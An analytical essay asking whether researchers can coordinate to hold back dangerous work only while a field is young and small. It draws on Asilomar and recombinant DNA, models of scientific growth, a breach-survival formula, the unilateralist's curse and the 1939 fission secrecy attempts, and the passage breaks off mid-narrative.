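# Restraint windows: can a research field hold back only while it is young and small?

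## What is a restraint window, and who says it closes?

Researchers sometimes agree among themselves to hold back work they think is dangerous. A restraint window is the period in which such an agreement could still bind nearly everyone able to do the work. Several scientists and writers on technology policy think these windows are open while a field is young and small, and close as it grows. If they are right, researchers who wait for firm evidence of danger may get it only after the window has closed.

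The usual example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists paused some experiments with it in 1974 and agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Paul Berg, who organised the conference, drew a lesson from it for all of science in *Asilomar 1975*, a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work with the wider public as early as possible on how to regulate a new technology, because once company scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late."

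Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with risks from AI), quotes that passage next to an interview that helps explain it. Berg recalled that after Asilomar, Congress set out to prohibit recombinant DNA research in the United States. Then Genentech, a company founded in 1976 to exploit the technique, sold shares to the public. A ban now looked "like shooting yourself in the foot", and the plan disappeared.

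That claim is about money and political will, not how many people could do the experiments, and it fits the later record only loosely. Companies had no obligation to follow the safety guidelines, yet Berg told Grace that they conformed more than almost any academic centre, since a firm that flouted the rules risked pickets and closure. The breach mentioned in Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) happened at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone insulin, though that race admittedly had a commercial prize. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, while the pause was still on. Commercial interest was therefore already present when restraint worked, though a little later it seems to have destroyed the appetite for a legal ban.

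### The argument, step by step

The more general argument puts growth where Berg put companies:

1. At first, few people can do the work.
2. Those few know one another and can persuade one another to hold back.
3. Growth adds people outside that circle, whom its members cannot reach.
4. One breach can undo the restraint for everybody.
5. So restraint has to begin early, before the growth.

*Coordinated restraint* is an agreement among researchers or organisations not to do, or not to publish, certain work. A *breach* occurs when a participant or an outsider does or publishes that work anyway. "Growth" can mean two things here. A field's *growth curve* plots the number of its researchers, laboratories or papers over time, and often rises slowly at first, then exponentially, then levels off. *Dispersal* is the spread of the ability to do the work to more people, organisations and countries.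 A field can triple its headcount inside the same five laboratories with hardly any dispersal, and a good published method can spread an ability without adding any full-time researchers. The threat to an agreement comes from dispersal, because the agreement has to hold everyone who *could* do the work, including people who have never tried.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several. Restraint has to be coordinated because a single developer can do only so much alone. A developer who is ahead can slow down and use the lead to work on safety, but only until competitors catch up. If a developer drops out, the danger remains because others continue.

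Carlsmith's essay also helps with the premise about persuasion. Dangerous research need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, so talk achieves nothing without enforcement. In Carlsmith's toy example, two countries could race to build an AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh a better place in the world afterwards. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, where each side wants to hold back provided that the other does.

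In a stag hunt, people need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need policing, and a few dozen researchers who meet at the same conferences can get that assurance easily. This is probably the best argument that a small group has a special advantage. But assurance doesn't work on anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, because, as Carlsmith points out, that person may go ahead regardless of what the others do.

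The argument also shows at most that an early start is necessary, though people tend to want it to show that an early start is enough. Starting early gets an agreement made, but it doesn't stop newcomers from arriving, and any of them can commit the breach that worried the founders. An early agreement lasts only if it slows dispersal, or if its members turn it into something that binds newcomers before they arrive. The US National Institutes of Health did this for recombinant DNA by making the guidelines a condition of its grants.

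### Doing and publishing, pausing and banning

The harm one breach does depends on what people have agreed to hold back. Time's *Doomsday* likens the biologists' appeal of 1974 to one from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might reach Germany. Both were attempts at self-policing, but the physicists could go on experimenting if they kept the results to themselves, while the biologists had to forgo certain experiments, including those with animal tumour viruses.

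A published result cannot be made secret again, so one defector ends an agreement not to publish, at least for that result. For an agreement not to run certain experiments, the effect of a breach depends on the danger. If the danger is a laboratory accident of limited reach, the risk rises roughly with the number of experiments, and an agreement that nine in ten laboratories keep still removes most of it. If the danger is an organism that could spread around the world, one laboratory may be enough to cause it. The premise that a single breach undoes everything is therefore true of only some dangerous work. Breaches are easier to detect when the agreement covers publication, because anyone can see a forbidden paper, while a forbidden experiment can stay hidden for years. An agreement not to publish also slows dispersal while it holds, which keeps its own restraint window open longer.

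Duration matters just as much. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. But Berg's committee had asked for a pause only until an international conference could assess the hazards, and the conference met seven months after the request was published. Researchers lose little in a pause that short, because they can do the experiments later and their competitors are waiting too. Under a lasting ban, someone may lose a career's work, and the ban has to hold throughout the field's growth, so perfect compliance with a seven-month pause is weak evidence that anyone would comply with a ban.

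### Four conditions in one phrase

"Young and small" combines four conditions that don't always occur together. The first is youth, meaning that little time has passed since the founding result. The second is small numbers, meaning that few people or organisations can do the work. The third is the *entry barrier*, which is whatever a newcomer must have before starting, such as money, equipment, skill or materials. The fourth is cohesion, which is whether the people who can do the work know one another and care what the others think.

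If a chemist discovered how to make a dangerous compound from hardware-shop ingredients and posted the recipe on a popular forum, the new field would have no restraint window even a week later. Thousands of strangers in dozens of countries could each do the work in an afternoon, and no meeting could gather them all. By contrast, a fifty-year-old field might depend on a ten-billion-dollar machine, of which only five exist. The people who would have to agree to hold back could then sit around one table, but the machine's price wouldn't guarantee that they would agree, since the five owners might hate each other.

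So youth is mostly a proxy for the other conditions. New techniques tend to be difficult, difficulty limits how many people use them, and people in small groups tend to know one another. Youth itself may keep the stakes low, since nobody has yet built a career or a company on the work. Berg's worry about corporations fits best here. A field's age can also mislead, because an old field may contain a young subfield, a new line of research with its own founding result and growth curve.

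### Who holds the argument, and in which version

People who think Asilomar could not happen again give different reasons. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach because "the community is far larger" and competition, heightened by commercial pressure, is more intense. The virologist Michael Imperiale points to lower barriers to entry as well as larger numbers. In a story from Michigan Public (2025), he recalled that "a very tiny number of people" did this work in 1975, and added that the tools have since become cheap and widely available.

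Berg gave a different reason, contentious views. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes him as writing that a conference on the biological disputes of 2008 would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". He told Grace that meetings on embryonic stem cells had failed because the argument was about religion and ethics, and people talked past each other about when life begins. Even a group of ten scientists could fail in this way. All three men were generalising from one famous case, and none offered a comparison that could show which change mattered most.

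*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Rick Korzekwa, 2023) draws on more cases. Korzekwa works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, where his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials (in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine). Korzekwa concluded that scientific communities, and individuals within them, seem to have particularly high leverage over a technology at early stages. The communities are small, and prestigious members sway them. That influence can also undermine restraint, as when one eminent climate scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research.

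Only the geoengineering case really supports the point about early leverage, though. The other two are cases of late restraint. Countries had been building nuclear power stations since the 1950s, but regulation and public opposition began to push up costs in the United States from about 1970, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether. Ethics boards enforce the caution about challenge trials. In both cases the restraint came mostly from laws and regulators, with little from researchers' agreements, and it did not depend on the field being young. Korzekwa warns that his write-up sounds more confident than he is. He also doubts that a research taboo would work for AI, which already has a large literature and many people with careers invested in it.

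In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moves the argument from researchers to governments. He writes about *frontier training*, the building of AI models at or beyond the most capable level so far reached. Barnett wants governments to keep the capacity to restrict frontier development sufficiently if major governments come to believe that continuing it poses unacceptable risks. They could lose that capacity in several ways, from the spread of AI chips to the release of a dangerous model.

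In this version, governments would rely on law and inspection, so researchers in different laboratories would not have to know or trust one another. The argument rests mostly on the entry barrier, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Small numbers still matter in one respect, because Barnett thinks that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, which would make it hard for a state to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. The field's youth plays no part in the argument, since AI research is decades old.

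Barnett also admits that the window has no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and people may discover a threshold only after crossing it. He infers that governments should act early. That is reasonable if precautions such as tracking chips are as cheap as he thinks. But someone could have drawn the same inference five years ago, and may still be able to draw it five years from now, so a government cannot use it to determine whether the window is wide open, nearly shut or already shut.

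### Is the technology coming anyway?

Much of the urgency in these arguments comes from the further assumption that someone is bound to build the technology once the window closes. Matthijs Maas, who works on law and AI governance, disputes this in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and he collects cases of both restraint and long delay.

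Some of the abandoned projects looked strategically valuable. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year initiative to develop "machines that think" and put the money into more applied computing. Other technologies were delayed. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and the English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

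These examples are mixed evidence. People hadn't thought of the flying shuttle, so its absence wasn't restraint. The weapons cases are better evidence. Governments gave up nuclear programmes long after the physics had spread, which counts against both inevitability and the view that restraint must come early or never. But these governments were mostly deciding for themselves, sometimes under a treaty, and they controlled the money and the materials, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether scientists can bind one another.

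Maas suspects that his list is too short, because abandoned technologies leave few records and people looking back tend to assume that a technology nobody built was never viable. He is probably right, but the list also leaves out failed attempts to hold a technology back, so it shows that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Maas is less optimistic about AI. Past projects were easier to drop when they needed long development with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution owned them, or when the public disliked them, and he finds those features weaker or missing in AI.

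## Why would growth make restraint harder?

The argument for early restraint depends on the prediction that the few dozen people who can do the work today will soon become thousands. Studies that count papers and authors have found that fields do tend to grow this much, though at very different speeds. They have also found that the people in a young field are often less close to one another than the argument assumes.

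### Slow, then fast, then flat

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, studied the growth of science by counting papers, journals and scientists. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) reported that these counts had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, an almost millionfold increase. He attributed this growth to old papers leading to new ones. The average paper is cited about once a year and each new paper contains about twelve citations, so the number of papers grows by roughly 8% a year. This growth is exponential because it is proportional to the number of papers that already exist.

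Growth can't stay exponential, because money and people run out. A 1963 review of Price's book *Little Science, Big Science* in The New York Review of Books pointed out that if exponential growth continued, there would be two scientists for every man, woman and child in the country within a century. So the curve bends and then flattens as it nears a ceiling, forming a stretched S. Price calculated that the bend takes about three doubling times, wherever the ceiling lies.

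Later work has corrected Price's rate. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases of publications and found growth of 4.1% a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years. They also found that five successive growth rates fitted the record better than a single one, and they link the changes in rate to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

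The output of a single field is less steady than that of science as a whole. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), a study of 175 fields through 1.5 million preprints, found that a field's output follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve that rises faster than it falls. On that curve, a field's output peaks when about 37% of its eventual papers have appeared.

The promising time to arrange coordinated restraint is the flat stretch at the start of the S. The flat stretch at the end is less promising because a field that has stopped growing has about as many people in it as it will ever have. Even if the field shrinks, the people who leave still know how to do the work. Price attributed science's growth of about 7% a year to a "birth rate" of perhaps 17% and a "death rate" of 10%, since most authors publish once or twice and stop. At those rates, a field of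 100 authors would have about 200 active authors after ten years, but some 340 people would have published in it, so an agreement among the active authors would leave out the other 140.

### Catching an idea

Teaching gives another reason for growth to feed on itself. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated a new idea as an infection that one researcher catches from another. They adapted a standard model of epidemics, which sorts everyone who might work in the field into four groups:

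- *Susceptible* researchers (S) could take up the idea but haven't yet met it.
- *Exposed* researchers (E) have met it and are learning to use it, but haven't published on it.
- *Publishing* researchers (I, for "infected") write papers on it and can pass it on.
- *Departed* researchers (R, for "recovered") no longer publish on it.

If N is the total, four equations describe how the groups change:

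```
dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N
dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N
dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI
dR/dt = γI
```

Each publishing researcher has β effective contacts a year, and a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, who then begin training. Trainees start to publish at rate κ, so training lasts 1/κ years on average. The ρ term lets trainees finish sooner if they keep meeting active researchers, though it made little difference in most of the fields. Researchers stop publishing at rate γ, so they publish for 1/γ years on average. The Λ term adds newcomers to the susceptible pool.

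At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so one publishing researcher recruits β people a year for 1/γ years. The product, β/γ, is the *reproductive number*, the average number of people one adopter passes the idea to. If it is above 1, the field grows. Later, more contacts are with people who already know the idea, so growth slows and the curve forms Price's S.

Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to counts of authors in six fields. Two are in theoretical physics, cosmological inflation (a sudden expansion of the early universe) and cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe). The others are prions (misshapen proteins that cause scrapie and mad cow disease), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The training and publishing times in the table are the inverses of the fitted rates.

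| Field | Susceptible at start | In training at start | Training time (years) | Publishing time (years) | Reproductive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 9,057 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 501 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
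| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The training times, from 1.4 to 5 years, are about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral job. The reproductive numbers, from about 2 to 64, are higher than those of most diseases, mainly because researchers go on spreading an idea for years. The estimate of 64, for research on inflation, is unreliable because that field grew linearly for more than twenty years, with no exponential phase, and the best fit depends only weakly on the contact rate.

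Carbon nanotube research shows that a young field can already have many potential contributors. The research took off after 1991, when Sumio Iijima of the Japanese company NEC found a new way to make nanotubes. The model's best fit has about 500 people in the exposed group at the start, against six or fewer in each of the other fields. Bettencourt and colleagues explain that many scientists were already working with fullerenes and similar forms of carbon, and were essentially ready to contribute. They had the equipment and skills, and lacked only Iijima's result. A group that wanted to hold back nanotube research in its first year would have had to persuade hundreds of people, most of whom had not yet published on nanotubes.

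Quantum computing, by contrast, has a literature that goes back to the late 1960s but grew very slowly for more than twenty years before taking off in the 1990s. By then the field was no longer young, but it was still small. An observer in 1985 could hardly have told from its growth curve whether the field was about to grow rapidly or would stay tiny.

The exposed group also matters for deciding whom to include in an agreement. Suppose a field has the training and publishing times of nanotube research and doubles every two years. In the model, it needs about nine trainees for every ten publishing researchers to supply that growth and replace the people who leave. An agreement among everyone who has published would then miss nearly half the people who can do the work or soon will.

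The model also gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy would stop a field from spreading. Epidemiologists can end an outbreak by preventing enough contacts to push the reproductive number below 1. By the same arithmetic, an agreement not to publish or teach would have had to block about 47% of the contacts that spread prion research and about 90% of those that spread nanotube research. These figures are probably too low, because people can also make discoveries independently, and the 500 fullerene chemists needed little teaching.

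The model fits all six curves very well, but it has nine adjustable numbers, and a smooth rising curve is not hard to fit with that many. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also chose 1990 as the year the susceptible pool started to grow. The fits show that contagion could have produced these curves, but they don't rule out that money, fashion or a public scare caused much of the growth, as bird flu outbreaks clearly did for research on H5N1.

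In the estimates, contact was most effective in the two purely theoretical fields and least effective in the laboratory fields of prions and nanotubes. This pattern makes sense whatever drives growth, because anyone with the right training can pick up a pencil-and-paper technique, while building a laboratory takes money and staff. A high entry barrier therefore keeps the initial numbers down and also slows recruitment.

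### Small groups of strangers

Growth would matter less if a field began as one circle of friends who could settle on norms before newcomers came. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur tested something close to this in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009). They mapped who had written papers together in the six fields above, as well as in superstring theory and cold fusion (a disputed claim to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature). In the young fields, they found small groups that had not written papers with one another. The groups joined only later into one network containing most of the authors.

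*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a project report on the same eight fields, suggests how this happens. Once researchers share concepts and techniques, people in different groups can work together, and young scientists who change institutions every few years carry the links with them. In inflation research, each time the number of authors doubled, the number of links between them grew by a factor of about 2.6. Cold fusion researchers never found a result that everyone could build on. The number of links between them grew only as fast as the number of authors, and although 1,637 people published on the subject, they never formed a single network.

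The size at which a field joins up varies widely. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, put it at 18 authors for bird flu, 61 for prions, 171 for quantum computing and 6,285 for sustainability science, with quantum computing in the middle of the nine fields they studied. The estimates for individual fields are unreliable. An earlier version of their analysis, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, had superstring theory joining up at 79 authors, while the later paper has 915. When a field first joins up, its network is a chain of tight cliques, with only a few people linking each clique to the next.

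A larger test gave a more mixed result. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 papers on condensed-matter physics into 50 topics. In 22 topics, scattered groups of authors joined into one dense network. In 17 they formed only a loose, branching network, and in 9 they formed no large network. Some of those 9 cases reflect missing data, since several experimental topics did join up in a fuller database.

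Citron and Way's other finding is more damaging. All these studies had counted two people as permanently linked once they had written a paper together. When Citron and Way removed links after two or five years without another joint paper, the large network in some topics formed much more slowly or not at all. The quantum computing network stayed connected with five-year links because its researchers kept writing papers with the same co-authors.

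So a small field is not necessarily cohesive. A new field may consist of a dozen groups in different cities, trained in different disciplines and perhaps racing one another to the same result. This fits the finding from the 175 fields that small interdisciplinary teams do the early work and large specialised teams do the later work. Still, co-authorship is a crude measure of cohesion. People who have never written a paper together may talk every week, and two authors linked only by a chain of a dozen collaborators may never have heard of each other. In a field of 60 people, someone can find and write to everyone, though strangers may be harder to convince than old friends.

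If the network studies are roughly right, the best time for an agreement may be after a field's groups have met but before its membership grows rapidly. Price's findings hint at an upper limit on its size. He found that papers at the research front form clusters, each typically the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two. He identified these clusters with "invisible colleges", the informal circles whose members keep up with one another's work. A field of several hundred people probably contains more than one such circle.

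### How long would an agreement last?

A little algebra shows how growth wears down an agreement. Suppose that n₀ laboratories could do the restrained work at the start, and that their number grows at rate g, so that after t years there are n₀e^(gt). Each laboratory breaches the agreement at a yearly rate p, independently of the others, and one breach ends it. In a very short time dt, the chance that some laboratory breaches is p·n₀·e^(gt)·dt. To last until year T, the agreement has to get through every such moment in turn, and multiplying all those chances together gives:

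**chance of no breach by year T = exp(−p·n₀·(e^(gT) − 1)/g)**

The quantity n₀(e^(gT) − 1)/g is the number of laboratory-years that have passed, where a laboratory-year is one laboratory having the ability for one year. Each laboratory-year carries the same small risk.

If a field starts with ten laboratories, the number doubles every two years, and each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of breaching the agreement, then the first five years contain 134 laboratory-years and the agreement has a 26% chance of surviving them. Without growth, there would be only 50 laboratory-years and a 61% chance of survival. The 1% is illustrative because nobody has measured the breach rate, p, for any real field, but the comparison is still useful.

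| Laboratories at start | Growth | Yearly breach rate | Chance of lasting five years | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 1% | 61% | 6.9 years |
| 10 | doubles every 17.3 years | 1% | 57% | 6.1 years |
| 10 | doubles every 2 years | 1% | 26% | 3.5 years |
| 100 | none | 1% | 0.7% | 8 months |
| 100 | doubles every 2 years | 1% | under 0.001% | 7 months |
| 100 | doubles every 2 years | 0.1% | 26% | 3.5 years |

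Growth at the average rate for science, as measured by Bornmann and colleagues, hardly weakens an agreement to hold back over five years. Only the very rapid growth of a fashionable new field does serious damage. In a field that starts with 100 laboratories, the main problem is size rather than growth, since half of such agreements would fail within about eight months even if no new laboratories arrived.

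Enforcement can make up for size. Cutting the breach rate from 1% to 0.1% gives 100 laboratories the same prospects as ten, because the formula depends only on the product of p and n₀. In a growing field, though, a single cut lowers the risk only temporarily. To hold the overall risk steady, the breach rate must keep falling as fast as the field grows, halving every two years in this example. If it halved every year instead, the chance that nobody would *ever* breach the agreement would be about 75%. Rules that reach newcomers through their funding, as the American guidelines on recombinant DNA did, are at least the right kind of tool for this, though such a steady decline may sound unrealistic.

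A ceiling on growth also helps the agreement last. If the number of laboratories rose from ten and levelled off towards 50, the agreement would have a 39% chance of lasting five years and a 6% chance of lasting ten. With unlimited growth, the ten-year chance is about 0.01%.

The formula also separates the conditions that people lump together as "young and small". The field's size sets n₀, the entry barrier affects both n₀ and g, and cohesion, if it has any effect, lowers p. The field's age isn't in the formula, so it can matter only through the other conditions.

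### Where the formula goes wrong

Real laboratories watch one another, so their breaches are not independent. A war or a large prize might tempt all of them at once. For the same average breach rate, this clustering makes an agreement more likely to survive than the formula suggests, because the breaches are concentrated in fewer cases. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 2%, depending on events that affect every laboratory. The average is still 1%, but the agreement's chance of surviving five years of rapid growth rises from 26% to 53%.

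Rivalry works in the opposite direction, because each laboratory may become more likely to cheat if a larger field means fiercer competition. If each laboratory's breach rate doubles whenever the number of laboratories doubles, the chance that restraint lasts five years falls to about 1%. This was the kind of worry Martin Rees had about larger communities and more intense competition. If he was right, the simple formula greatly overestimates the chance that restraint will hold in a growing field.

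Laboratories will also have different breach rates, but this matters little for the overall risk, which depends on the sum of the individual rates. Nine perfectly reliable laboratories and one with a breach rate of 10% are about as risky as ten with a rate of 1% each. The first group is easier to police, though, because an enforcer can watch one suspect laboratory more easily than ten ordinary ones.

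Unequal rates do matter if the newcomers differ from the founders. Suppose ten founding laboratories have an annual breach rate of 0.1%, because they know one another and made the promise themselves, while every later arrival has a rate of 2%. The founders alone would have a 95% chance of keeping their agreement for five years, but with the newcomers the chance falls to 18%. The argument for a restraint window is most convincing in this case, and it has little to do with the founders' own reliability.

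Counting every laboratory in a field may also overstate the growth that matters. Price found that about half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total, so 1,000 people out of a million would produce half the literature. If the number of laboratories able to do the restrained work grew only as the square root of the field, it would double every four years instead of every two, and the five-year chance would be 45%. This slower growth is plausible while the work is hard, but once somebody has published a reliable method, ordinary laboratories can do the work too.

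Finally, a single breach may not be enough to cause the harm. If only one breach in ten led to disaster, the chance of getting through five years of rapid growth without a disaster would be 87%. Some agreements could also survive a breach. In the example of ten laboratories doubling every two years, an agreement that collapses only at the second breach has a 61% chance of lasting five years. That is the same chance as for an agreement that collapses at the first breach in a field that doesn't grow. But an agreement can survive the first breach only if the offender is penalized. If the other laboratories conclude that they were foolish to hold back, the agreement will in practice end with the first breach, whatever its terms.

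### When well-meaning people disagree about the danger

So far p has been just a number, with no explanation of why anyone would break a promise. Greed and rivalry are obvious reasons, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that growth would be a problem even if everybody cared only about the common good.

Suppose each of N people could publish a dangerous result, and each will do so only if they think it would do more good than harm. The true value of publishing is negative, but nobody knows this, so each person makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but it takes only one person to publish, so the most optimistic person decides. If each person has a chance q of wrongly judging the result safe, the chance that somebody publishes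 is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues worked through an example in which an action's harm is as large as a typical error in estimating it (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). A person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The researchers call this effect the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an object's worth tends to win it and pay too much.

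How big a group can hold back depends on how clear the danger is. In the same model, if the harm is twice the typical error, a group of about 30 people has a 50% risk of publication. If the harm is three times the error, the group can grow to about 500 before the risk is that high. So even a handful of careful scientists can fail to hold back when the danger is moderate, though hundreds may succeed when it is obvious. Better evidence has the same effect as greater harm, because it shrinks the errors. This complicates the case for acting early, when the group is smallest but people's estimates of the danger are probably at their worst.

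Growth also plays a different role in the two models. In the survival formula, an agreement among a fixed group eventually fails because the risk returns every year. In the curse model, people who have judged the work too dangerous, and never change their minds, can hold back indefinitely. Only growth threatens restraint in this model, because each newcomer makes a new estimate of the danger. Real groups must lie somewhere in between, since people do change their minds when a war breaks out or a rival gets close.

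The newcomer may also be someone the group never considered. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publishing would.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. The group can pool its evidence, vote and abide by the result, or defer to a law or an institution. A person who can't talk to the others can still set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, each person in a group of two should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. All of this is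 easier in a small field, because holding a vote requires a list of voters, and setting the threshold correctly requires at least a rough idea of how many others could act.

Even in a small field, a vote on restraint is biased towards going ahead if only people able to do the work can take part, because those who think it too dangerous may never learn to do it, or may leave. The same selection could raise the breach rate as a field grows, since the newcomers it attracts mostly think the work is worth doing. Letting outsiders vote would correct the bias, but their votes bind people in a laboratory only if those people have agreed to respect them.

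The curse can also work in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's consent, one person who misjudges it can block it, as a single permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A pact that takes effect only when every laboratory has signed is therefore harder to start in a large field, as well as harder to keep.

One objection is that history has often vindicated people who broke ranks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the unsuccessful ones. They add that scholars in earlier centuries were probably too deferential, so encouragement to act alone helped them, whereas scientists today win prizes for originality and need that encouragement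 less.

That answer is fair for work whose dangers are real and hard to reverse, but weaker where the founders of an agreement were wrong about the danger. The survival formula counts every breach as a failure, even one by someone who had correctly concluded that the forbidden experiment was harmless.

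## Did early restraint work for nuclear fission and recombinant DNA?

Within weeks of the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists tried to keep part of the research secret and failed. They tried again a year later, when many more people were working on fission, and largely succeeded. In 1974, about a year after two colleagues had made the recombinant DNA technique easy, biologists asked one another to put off some experiments with it, and everyone seems to have complied. All three attempts came within about two years of the field's founding result. If a field's youth and small size mattered most, the physicists' first attempt should have been the most successful.

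### Fission reaches the newspapers

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that neutrons, which are uncharged particles, could split uranium. The physicists Lise Meitner, in Sweden, and Otto Frisch, in Denmark, explained how. Each split releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, but using that energy depended on whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons. If enough come out, they can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and a chain reaction follows.

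Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, the year he fled Germany. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes a plan that Szilard put to the head of physics at Oxford in the mid-1930s. Physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" to take any. This is the argument for a restraint window, and he made it about three years before anyone discovered fission. The plan failed because leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable (rightly, for the elements he then had in mind) and scientific secrecy was alien to them.

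When fission was discovered, the news spread too fast for anyone to contain. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces its spread almost day by day. Frisch confirmed the effect in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939. Niels Bohr, who was bringing the news to America, hoped to keep it quiet until the Europeans' papers appeared, but it slipped out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. A team at Columbia University repeated the experiment on 25 January. Two days later, team member John Dunning wrote in his notebook that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what it might mean internationally. But Bohr and Enrico Fermi had already told a conference in Washington. On 28 January a Washington newspaper put the story on its front page, and two more American laboratories confirmed the result. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about it while having his hair cut and rushed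 out to tell his student.

So nobody could have kept fission itself secret after January. The neutrons were another matter, because nobody had yet found them.

### Szilard's appeal

Szilard, by then in New York without a job, asked Fermi through Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he put the chance at about 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* that both sides thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing the possibility down and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

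On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. Their letters and cables survive, and this first letter was tentative. Szilard said he was writing only because he might send a cable in some weeks. He warned that a chain reaction could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing but had decided nothing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy.

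No cable followed for weeks. In early March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons at Columbia, and Fermi's team found them by a different method. On 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued with Fermi about whether to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but accepted that he was outnumbered and agreed to ask for a delay. They then learned that *Nature* had just published the same discovery by Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski.

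Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had shown that fission releases neutrons but not how many, and a chain reaction depends on the number. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

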